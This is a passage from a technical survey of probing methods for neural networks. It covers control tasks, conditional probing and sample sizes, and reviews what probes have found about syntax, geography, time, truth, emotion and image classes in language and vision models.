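In the study by Conneau and colleagues, the closest thing to a directly trained model is a network that learned to write out sentence trees from the same parser that supplied the probe's labels. They regard its high scores as probably an artefact, because it had learned the parser's habits. But this makes it more useful as a skyline, an estimate of how high a probe could score, because the labels share those habits. It scored 90.9% on tense, so the translation networks had almost no room to improve. On the depth of the sentence tree, it scored 63.8%, against 51 to 52% for the translation networks, so they had made much less of the tree readable than the sentences allow.

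On tense, then, 87.8% is an unimpressive score.

### Why untrained networks do so well

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that the gap between trained and untrained networks depends heavily on how much data the probe gets. They probed for 45 part-of-speech tags and compared an untrained network with one trained on 63 million sentences to predict words. Their baseline gave each word the tag it most often had in the probe's training data. The network results are for the first layer that uses context.

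| Share of the probe's training data | Commonest tag per word | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (about 50,000 sentences in the whole dataset) | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

Training the network seems to add only three points to the probe's score when the probe has all the data, but it adds twenty when the probe has 1% of the data, and the untrained network then falls below the simple baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples uses the untrained network to work out which words are nearby, then memorises the tags that go with each combination. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained network's advantage on part of speech therefore can't come from a better record of the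 words. Varying the amount of data also roughly shows what description length measures in a single number.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) directly measured how much a probe can memorise. Voita and Titov took their random tags from this method. For part of speech, it works as follows.

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags.
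2. Relabel the text so that every occurrence of a word carries that word's random tag. If "run" drew "adjective", it is an adjective in every sentence, in the training set and the test set alike.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same frozen representations, with the random tags as labels, and score it on the test set.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

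No rule connects the words with their random tags, so the probe has to learn each pairing separately. The highest score it can expect is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. These are the results for the first context-using layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
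| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than twenty points on the random ones. Cutting that layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags but removes much of the probe's capacity to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, left the large probe's selectivity at 4.1.

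Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, predicting which word each word grammatically depends on. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A simple probe that compares words in pairs got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer got 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. Its 92.3% could therefore reflect memorisation, though ELMo may still represent the grammar. Hewitt and Liang accept that the larger probe may be the right choice here, because the simpler one seems to miss part of what ELMo represents.

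Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. Linear probes predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The second layer's accuracy was barely higher than the untrained network's, but its selectivity was the highest of the three at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. The random tags were hardest to learn from the second layer, which suggests that a word's identity is harder to read there and that the probe must be getting part of speech from something else.

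Pimentel and colleagues object to this approach. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they question why memorisation should be penalised when so much of knowing a language is remembering its words. This is a good reason not to choose a probe on selectivity alone, but it is a less persuasive argument against using control tasks as a warning. If a probe can reach 93% on meaningless tags, then 97% on real ones is weak evidence that the network groups words by part of speech.

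### A probe that passed one control and failed another

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise a different objection in *Probing via Prompting*. Their probe is a learned prefix rather than a classifier. The prefix is a series of up to 200 artificial "words" placed before the text, which steers the frozen language model GPT-2 into giving the label as its next word. They compared it with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a version with random weights.

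| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The prefix barely beats guessing the most common tag (12.58%) on the untrained network, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. But it has the worst selectivity of the three probes, because it also scores 74.48% on random tags with the trained network. Li and colleagues blame the control task, which assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. All three probes did much worse on random tags with the untrained network than with the trained one, so the representation matters too.

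They are right that the control score reflects how easily the word can be read as well as how much the probe can memorise, because each random tag depends on the word. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and Hewitt and Liang used it that way when they compared ELMo's layers. But the prefix scored 74.48% on random tags, so it can learn thousands of arbitrary pairings between words and tags when it has a working network to steer. Its low score on random weights only shows that it can't do so when the network is useless. Some of its 94.28% on real tags could therefore come from the same kind of memorising.

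### Control functions

A control task changes the labels and leaves the representation alone. Pimentel and colleagues proposed doing the reverse. A control function c removes something from the representation h, and the labels z stay as they are. The quantity of interest is the gain:

G = I(h; z) − I(c(h); z)

The control function reduces BERT's representation of a word in its sentence to the word alone, then looks up that word's fastText vector. The gain is the information the rest of the sentence adds. In theory it can't be negative, but estimates of it can be, as the comparison of BERT and fastText on part of speech showed. For the type of grammatical link between a word and the word it depends on, the estimated gain was positive in all eleven languages and largest in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12% of the total uncertainty.

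Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. A probe's loss equals H(z) − I(h; z) + K, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the cost of the probe's wrong probabilities. Let K_c be the same cost for the probe in the control experiment. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives:

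- for a control task, I(h; z) − (K − K_c) + a constant
- for a control function, G − (K − K_c)

Both have the same kind of error term, which is zero if the probe falls equally short of the ideal on the real task and on the control.

The equivalence is weaker than it appears because Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random labels are independent of the representation to show that the two K_c terms hardly matter. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the labels aren't independent, because the representation reveals the word and the word determines the label. K_c then measures the probe's failure to memorise the labels, which differs greatly between a linear probe and one with a hidden layer.

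The experiments don't settle the matter either. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings in three languages by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations were 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one kind of control gives correlations just as low (0.06 to 0.18). It seems fairer to say that these criteria all gave quite different rankings.

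### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide what a layer contributes. Suppose that a word alone is enough to determine its part of speech 90% of the time, and that a layer contains only the information needed for the other 10%. A probe on the layer alone would do worse than one on the word alone, so the difference would be negative even though the layer contains the information that the word lacks.

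Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to fix this. They train one probe on the baseline B joined to the layer's representation h, and another on B joined to a list of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates the V-information that h adds to B:

I_V(h → z | B) = H_V(z | B) − H_V(z | B, h)

The layer now gets credit for anything new and loses nothing for leaving out what B already supplies.

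They used this to follow up Hewitt and Liang's puzzle about ELMo, with the fixed word embeddings as the baseline. Under plain subtraction, the first layer was 0.20 bits better than the baseline on part of speech and the second 0.16 bits better. Under conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the gap between the two layers therefore came from information about the word itself, which fits what the selectivities had suggested. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers, plain subtraction makes part-of-speech information seem to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that the information that depends on context persists much deeper. For names of people and places, and for sentiment, the choice of method made no difference.

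Conditional probing is narrower than a control task because it does not measure how well the probe would do on meaningless labels, but it measures more directly what a layer adds.

### How many examples a probe needs

All of these comparisons measure the difference between two scores, and a small difference can be due to chance. If a probe gets 87.8% on 1,000 independent test examples, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. With 10,000 examples, it is about 0.6 points.

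When two probes take the same test, the examples that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the rest. If n₁ is the number of examples that only the first probe gets right, and n₂ the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose that among 1,000 examples n₁ is 60 and n₂ is 40. The accuracies differ by two points, and χ² is 400/100 = 4, just above the usual threshold of 3.84.

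Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, drew many samples of test examples and measured the share in which this test detected a difference. That share is the test's power, and the conventional target is 0.8. On the tense task, 1,024 test sentences were too few to distinguish BERT from averaged word vectors, but 4,096 were enough. When the probe had to spot swapped words, 256 were enough to distinguish BERT from a version deliberately damaged by training on scrambled text. On that same task, even 16,384 did not distinguish a linear probe from one with a small hidden layer, most likely because there was no meaningful difference between them.

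Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for the number of training examples, based on a small pilot study. If the pilot shows a gap d between two accuracies, the formula asks for enough examples to keep each probe within d/2 of the best probe of its kind:

n = 8 ln(2|F| / δ) / d²

Here |F| is the number of different probes that the weights can express, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. With the values used, the formula gives about 384/d² examples, which is about 22,000 for a gap of 13 points and 3.8 million for a gap of one point. Because d is squared, small changes in the estimated gap can greatly change the recommended number. For BERT against averaged word vectors, pilots of different sizes led to recommendations from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples.

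The paper also miscounts the possible settings of the probe's weights. It multiplies the 2³² possible values of a weight by the 769 weights, but 769 weights can be set in (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ ways. With the right count, the formula would require about 350 times as many examples. The power simulations don't depend on this count and are the better guide to how many examples are needed.

### A control for position in a chain of thought

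Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to anything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show one way to do so in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. In a chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. For each word fragment in the chain, they copied the model's activations at a late layer into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations alone.

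The average AUC was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. Activations from one chain resemble each other, so Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each question's activations together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise the probe could have scored well by recognising the question.

A probe could also score well just by detecting how far along a chain an activation comes from, because early activations recover the answer more often than later ones. Assigning random tags to words wouldn't reveal this shortcut, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls based on position.

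The *origin control* assigns a random label to each position and uses it for that position in every chain. All activations from position 12 might be labeled "recovering" and all those from position 13 "failed". A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position. The *within-position control* keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at each position. If 30 of 100 chains recover the answer at position 12, then 30 activations from that position are still labeled "recovering" after the shuffle, but which 30 is random. A probe can now score above chance only by learning how often chains recover the answer at each position.

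| AUC, average over 25 tasks | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

A probe can read position, since the origin control is well above 0.5, but the success rate of each position explains little of the real score. The averages don't show that Qwen's probe failed on one task, which was about judging causes. Its AUC there was 0.524, slightly below the origin control and only 0.042 above the within-position control, so there is no good evidence that it read anything.

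The same steps work for other properties: researchers name a shortcut the probe might take, construct labels that only this shortcut can predict, and train the same kind of probe on them with the same data split. Each control tests only for the shortcut it was built for. For example, some questions are easier than others, and a probe that could recognize easy questions from their activations would score higher than both position controls, because the shuffle mixes labels across questions. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this.

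## What probes have found in language models

Grammar was the natural first target for probes because linguists had already labelled large amounts of text by hand and nobody had built grammar into the new networks. Between 2016 and 2018, Adi and colleagues and then Conneau and colleagues used probes to test which properties of a sentence can be read from the list of numbers a network uses to represent it.

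Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to study how small networks they had trained solve arithmetic written in words, such as "(five minus (two plus three))". A network could work out the inner bracket first, with interim results of 2 and 5, and then subtract from five. It could also keep a running total of 5, 3 and 0, swapping plus and minus where a bracket requires it. The probes predicted the running total better than the interim results of the first method, and the researchers concluded that the networks compute something close to the running total. As Belinkov notes, this treats a good probe score as evidence of how the network solves its task. That is a stronger conclusion than that a probe can read the property from the network.

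### Edge probing and the order of BERT's layers

Before neural networks became standard, language software worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the grammatical structure, and later ones found names, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles) and matched expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

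"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" uses edge probing, a method that puts every task into one format. The probe receives the activations for one or two stretches of words and predicts a label, such as the relation between them. It doesn't see the rest of the sentence, so any information it has about the context must come from BERT. The paper applies this method to eight tasks on a frozen BERT with 24 layers, and measures in two ways how deep in the network the information for each task appears.

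The first measure lets a probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learn the weights s_ℓ, which add up to one. The average layer is then Σ ℓ·s_ℓ. For the second, they trained a series of probes, starting with one that reads only the word embeddings (layer 0) and giving each later probe one more layer. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is

Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

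If layer 1 adds six points, layer 2 adds three and layer 3 adds one, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 3)/10 = 1.5.

On both measures, part of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But the two measures gave different depths for many tasks, with the largest improvements in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to shortcuts that solve the easy cases. At layer 0, for example, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct. Some tasks about meaning had no clear location, with weights spread almost evenly over the network.

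The order also holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a place. In later layers, once probes could identify Toronto as the side being beaten, the label changed to organisation (the team).

*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) somewhat weakened the pipeline claim by examining context length, meaning how much of the sentence a prediction requires. Coreference often links distant words, whereas a part-of-speech tag may need only a neighbouring word. The study could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by changing the mix of examples with short and long contexts in the probing data. A ranking of tasks by layer therefore partly reflects how far apart the relevant words are in each dataset.

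Results on other networks are mixed too. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) probed seven networks in six languages, including Swahili, Igbo and isiXhosa. Selectivity for part of speech was low in the early layers, peaked in the deeper ones and fell slightly at the end. Probes for the topic of a news article did about equally well at every layer. This doesn't look like a pipeline that starts with part of speech, but some of the difference comes from measuring selectivity, which tends to be low in early layers because a word's identity, and so its random tag, is usually easiest to read there.

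In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) chose layer 3 of RoBERTa's twelve layers to probe for both part of speech and dependency labels. In a version trained on a hundred languages, they chose layer 9 for both properties in English and Italian. They also found that related categories overlap. Subtracting the average representation of auxiliary verbs ("has", "will") cut the probe's accuracy on ordinary verbs by 53%, while subtracting the average for ordinary verbs cut its accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%.

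*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), which compares the geometry of representations, describes an emerging consensus that syntax is encoded in earlier layers than semantics, and reports results that partially confirm it. The safest claim is that properties that depend on more context tend to become readable in later layers. The evidence for a fixed sequence of separate stages is much weaker.

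### The structural probe

Most probes predict labels, but Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to read a sentence's whole dependency tree at once. Such a tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "dogs chase black cats", "dogs" and "cats" both depend on "chase", and "black" depends on "cats". The tree distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "chase" and "black" are two links apart even though they are neighbours in the sentence.

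The probe is a matrix B, the same for every sentence, that defines a squared distance between the representations of words i and j:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B so that these values match the tree distances as closely as possible. The predicted tree for a new sentence is the set of links that connects all its words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of links that match the hand-drawn tree.

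| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9% |
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first context-using layer | 77.0% |
| BERT (24 layers), layer 15 | 82.5% |

The probe scores more than 20 points higher on BERT than on the untrained network, a much larger gap than Conneau and colleagues found for most of the sentence properties they tested. The probe is also restricted, since it can only stretch, rotate and discard directions.

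Tests on controlled sentences have exposed weaknesses in structural probes that average scores on ordinary text hide. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), these probes tend to link nearby words whether or not they are syntactically related, and they do badly on deeply nested sentences. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 open-weight models and found that how well probes read syntax from a model doesn't predict how well the model does on targeted tests of grammar, so a probe's success may be weak evidence of the model's command of grammar.

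### Where a city is and when a person died

Place and time make good test cases because the right answers are undisputed numbers. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) extended Gupta and colleagues' work on countries and cities to networks that use context. They put 3,527 city names into short sentences such as "He lives in X", averaged each name's activations over the last four layers, and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities.

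| Representation | Mean error, linear probe | With shuffled coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (word embeddings) | 3,447 km | 6,870 km |
| BERT, 12 layers | 3,780 km | 6,920 km |
| BERT, 24 layers | 3,077 km | 6,911 km |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 km | 7,070 km |

All the models clearly beat the control, but a prediction that is off by 3,000 km identifies little more than the continent. When the probe had a hidden layer, Word2Vec had the lowest error, at 2,612 km. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the networks encode only limited geographic information, though larger ones seemed to encode more.

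Two years later, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, repeated the experiment with far larger models and more data. They ran each name through Llama 2, stored the activations at its last word fragment for every layer, and fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

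R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here ẑ is the probe's guess and z̄ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. These are the results on held-out names at 60% of the network's depth:

| Property | Number of names | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location, places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
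| Location, places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The scores rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Adding a hidden layer to the probe or explicitly prompting the model for the coordinates barely improved them. Putting ten random word fragments before the name noticeably lowered them.

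Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent, and concluded the latter. They did not test word embeddings on the same data, the baseline that had done so well in 2021. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, added that baseline, using the same names and the same kind of probe. The table covers the names for which all the representations were available.

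| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the words of the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

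GloVe is a set of fixed word embeddings based on which words tend to appear near each other. A probe on averaged GloVe embeddings gets more than halfway to Llama's score on places. Barenholtz also found that British spellings such as "organising" have vectors closer to those of eastern place names, while the names of American universities are closer to western ones. A probe can combine such associations to estimate longitude fairly well, even though none of these words specifies a longitude.

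Wikipedia2Vec also has a vector for each article, and probes on these vectors predict year of death nearly as well as probes on Llama. But the article vectors have an advantage because each already belongs to an identified person or place, whereas Llama has to infer which one a name refers to. They also benefit from coming from Wikipedia, which supplied the place names as well. On places, Llama's median error is less than a third of the article vectors' error, a difference that isn't apparent from the R² values.

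### A map, or facts stored one by one?

Suppose a probe correctly reads Lyon's latitude from the city's name. The network might store Lyon's position as a separate fact, store only that Lyon is in France, or place Lyon on something like a map. Each possibility would lead to different predictions when the probe is tested on new places.

| What the network stores | New places in familiar countries | Places in a region left out of the probe's training |
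|---|---|---|
| A separate fact for each place | Probe fails | Probe fails |
| Which country a place is in | Probe lands near the middle of the country | Probe fails |
| A position along shared north–south and east–west directions | Probe succeeds | Probe succeeds |

The first possibility can't fully explain the high scores on held-out names, because a probe can't learn where Lyon is from unrelated facts about Marseille and Osaka. The second still could. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a network has one direction for each country, a probe can weight each direction by that country's latitude. The geography would then be in the probe, which learned it from the labels.

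Barenholtz calculated that a probe could reach an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude by always guessing the average position of the correct country. Those scores are higher than any language model's in either study. For year of death, knowing only the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. A high R² on a worldwide dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has an internal map of the world. The better measure is how well the probe orders places within a country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama 2 7B and 0.06 for GloVe.

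Holding out whole regions should separate the second possibility from the third. Gurnee and Tegmark did this one country at a time. They measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than that place's own prediction, so random guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of the probe's training data. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right spot. When a New York borough was held out, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to guessing. When a century was held out, it hardly changed (0.115 to 0.119). They call the result weak evidence for a real map, because the network could also have features for regions that cross borders. A probe trained without Portugal could still place it near Spain using features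 the two countries share.

Barenholtz ran a harder test, leaving out one continent at a time. Every representation then gave worse predictions than guessing the average. For Llama 2 7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude was 152 degrees. Results for time were a little better. With whole periods left out, R² was 0.19 for Llama and slightly below zero for GloVe and Word2Vec.

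It is tempting to conclude that there is no map, but a probe could also fail this test if the map is curved. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why we should expect curves. Let P_i be how often word i appears in text, and P_ij how often words i and j appear near each other. They assume that for words on a calendar, a timeline or a map, the association between two words depends only on the distance between them:

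P_ij = P_i · P_j · C(distance between i and j)

Word embeddings store the strongest patterns in the table of associations between words. For months and years, the real associations are described well by assuming that they depend only on distance in time. When associations depend only on distance, the patterns are waves, and the slowest waves are the strongest. For the months, the two main components are a sine and a cosine over the year, which together form a circle. For US states, the main components vary slowly across the country. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns inside a large language model.

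A linear probe can recover a coordinate by adding up such waves, much as a sum of sine curves can approximate a straight line. With r components, the squared error provably shrinks roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. But a sum of waves that follows a straight line over Europe, Africa and Asia need not continue straight across the Atlantic. A probe's success on a continent left out of its training would be strong evidence of a map in linear form, but failure would be consistent with either a curved map or a list of countries.

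A different test gives better evidence that Llama 2 stores more than the country. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict. The probe's overall R² fell to about zero, which confirms that it had relied mostly on the country. Yet a new probe trained on what was left ordered places within their countries with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the information that the word embeddings also contained lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore seems to hold a coarse map that encodes a place's country much more strongly than its position within the country. It is not yet known whether the finer information is a continuous position or membership of smaller regions.

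The theory also weakens the contrast between statistics and maps that Gurnee and Tegmark began with. If nearby places appear together more often in text, a map-like arrangement follows from the statistics alone. Such an arrangement can persist even when some of the statistics are removed. Karkada and colleagues deleted the associations between months and still recovered the circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. This lends support to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection, in *muddles about models*, that a correlation with place or time is not yet a model of the world. But it is not evidence against a map, because a map can itself be a summary of statistics.

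Studies of newer models mostly agree that the map is coarse. A replication on Llama 3 8B, *there is a globe in your llm*, reports an average error of 535 miles, measured straight through the Earth. That figure understates the error because it leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places, for which the model couldn't name the right country. *GPSBench* (2026), which tests models' answers rather than their activations, finds that their geographic knowledge is reliable at large scales but much weaker for the locations of individual cities. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recover the order of dates and places from a model's output embeddings by simple projection. They train no probe, so the geography can't have come from a probe's training labels. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large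 Language Models* (2026) gives a model a numerical encoding of location as an extra input and tests it on regions absent from its training. Its probes suggest that the extra input makes the hidden representations more spatially organised.

Some probes can score well on geography questions by detecting wording rather than information about location. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) probed Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models on questions such as whether one English district lies west of another. The probes had to name the type of relation in each question (direction, distance, topology or a combination). Linear probes on Llama and Qwen were more than 99.9% accurate, and about 76% accurate on a region left out of training. But each question states the relation in words, so a probe only needs to detect a phrase such as "west of". The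 score of about 76% was also nearly identical for models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, which suggests that the drop has more to do with the test data than with what the models represent. When the models themselves had to pick the right district from three, none got more than 72% right.

### Whether a statement is true

A probe for truth would be more useful than one for latitude, because it might show that a model's activations distinguish true from false even when its answers don't. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected about 6,000 short statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and companies. They took the activations at the end of each statement and trained a probe with three hidden layers to label it true or false. To keep the probe from just learning facts about a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested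 it on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71% for OPT 6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, at a middle layer of each. A similar probe on BERT's representations did little better than chance (50%).

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a simpler probe. They read the activations at the closing full stop in a middle layer of Llama models. The probe's direction is the average for true statements minus the average for false ones:

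w = μ_true − μ_false

The probe classifies a statement as true if its activations lie far enough along the direction w. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were highly accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, which share almost no vocabulary with the training data. Marks and Tegmark also trained baseline probes to separate likely from unlikely text. These baseline probes did poorly on several of the truth datasets, so the truth probes were detecting more than how probable the wording was.

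These probes have trouble with negation. The words in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" belong together equally well, but only the first statement is true. A probe trained only on positive statements can succeed by detecting whether the words belong together, and it will then misclassify negated statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements in their own data separated along different directions depending on whether they contained "not". Training on statements together with their opposites improved results, because the probe then had to find a direction that works for both. A good score on held-out topics is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth, unless the test also separates truth from word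 association.

### Emotion and pain

The same problem affects recent claims about inner states. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters feeling a given emotion, without naming it, and then read the emotion from the model's activations while it processed the stories. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) did the same for sentences that describe pain, in 25 open-weight models. Both studies used differences between average activations, much like Marks and Tegmark.

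Barenholtz repeated both analyses with averaged word embeddings, using newly generated stories for the emotions because the originals weren't public. The embeddings identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Stories that avoid the word "grief" can still contain other words associated with it. For distinguishing pain sentences from matched control sentences, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.88 with word embeddings and 0.91 to 1.00 with the language models.

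The gap was larger when the task was to tell pain from intense pleasant experiences. Word embeddings had an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71, while the study of the 25 models reports that all of them separated the two. Comparisons like this, where vocabulary is less predictive of the answer, are better evidence that a probe is reading something the network has computed.

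## How readable the class becomes from layer to layer of an image classifier

An image classifier is trained to name classes, such as "lion" or "mug", so the class is the property we would most expect its layers to make readable. To see where in the network the class becomes readable, researchers fit a separate linear probe to each layer, using the network's own classes as labels. Because the network's output layer is also linear, each probe's error shows roughly how well the network would classify images if its output layer were placed at that depth.

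### Alain and Bengio's experiments

Alain and Bengio began with a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture, and two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes all the activations of the previous layer as input. They put a probe before and after every step. In the untrained network, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% on the way through, although every layer was random. The biggest improvement came at the first step that replaces negative numbers with zero. That step turns weighted sums of pixels, which are all that earlier probes have, into many random non-linear features, some of which happen to be useful.

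After ten passes through the training data, the error fell from each layer to the next, with one exception. But the untrained network is a demanding baseline here, because training could improve on it by at most two percentage points.

Layers with random weights can also make classes harder to separate. Alain and Bengio generated 100 artificial datasets in which a linear rule separates two classes perfectly, and passed each through an untrained network of 32 fully connected layers. Probes on the input made almost no errors, but the error rate rose with depth towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. They think this helps explain why very deep networks are hard to train. The last layers start out with nearly useless activations, so the weight changes computed from them are nearly useless too.

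Alain and Bengio probed the output of each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. The probes' error fell from 99% to 31%, with the decrease spread over the blocks and one tiny rise at the eighth. The 31% is probably a little too high. The last probe and ResNet-50's output layer both use the averaged activations of the last block, so the best probe there should do about as well as the network itself. The ordinary ResNet in Jacobsen and colleagues' comparison misclassified only 24.7% of the test images. Some of the difference probably comes from how Alain and Bengio fitted the probe.

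Probes can also expose a fault that the training loss hides, because the loss depends only on the network's output. Alain and Bengio built an MNIST network with 128 fully connected layers, deliberately twice the depth at which training started to break down. They then added a skip connection, a shortcut that carries the input straight to layer 64, where it joins the output of layer 63. With the shortcut, ordinary training worked and the loss went down, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through layers 1 to 63 however long the network trained, even though their weights weren't zero.

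In a companion experiment, adding an extra output, with its own loss, at every sixteenth layer made the 128-layer network trainable. The error then usually fell at one layer before it fell at the next.

### What pooling and subsampling do to the profile

The last block of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 channels at each of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352 activations per picture. A probe for 1,000 classes would need about 100 million weights to read them all, roughly four times as many as ResNet-50 has. Averaging each channel over its 49 positions leaves 2,048 numbers, so the probe needs about two million weights.

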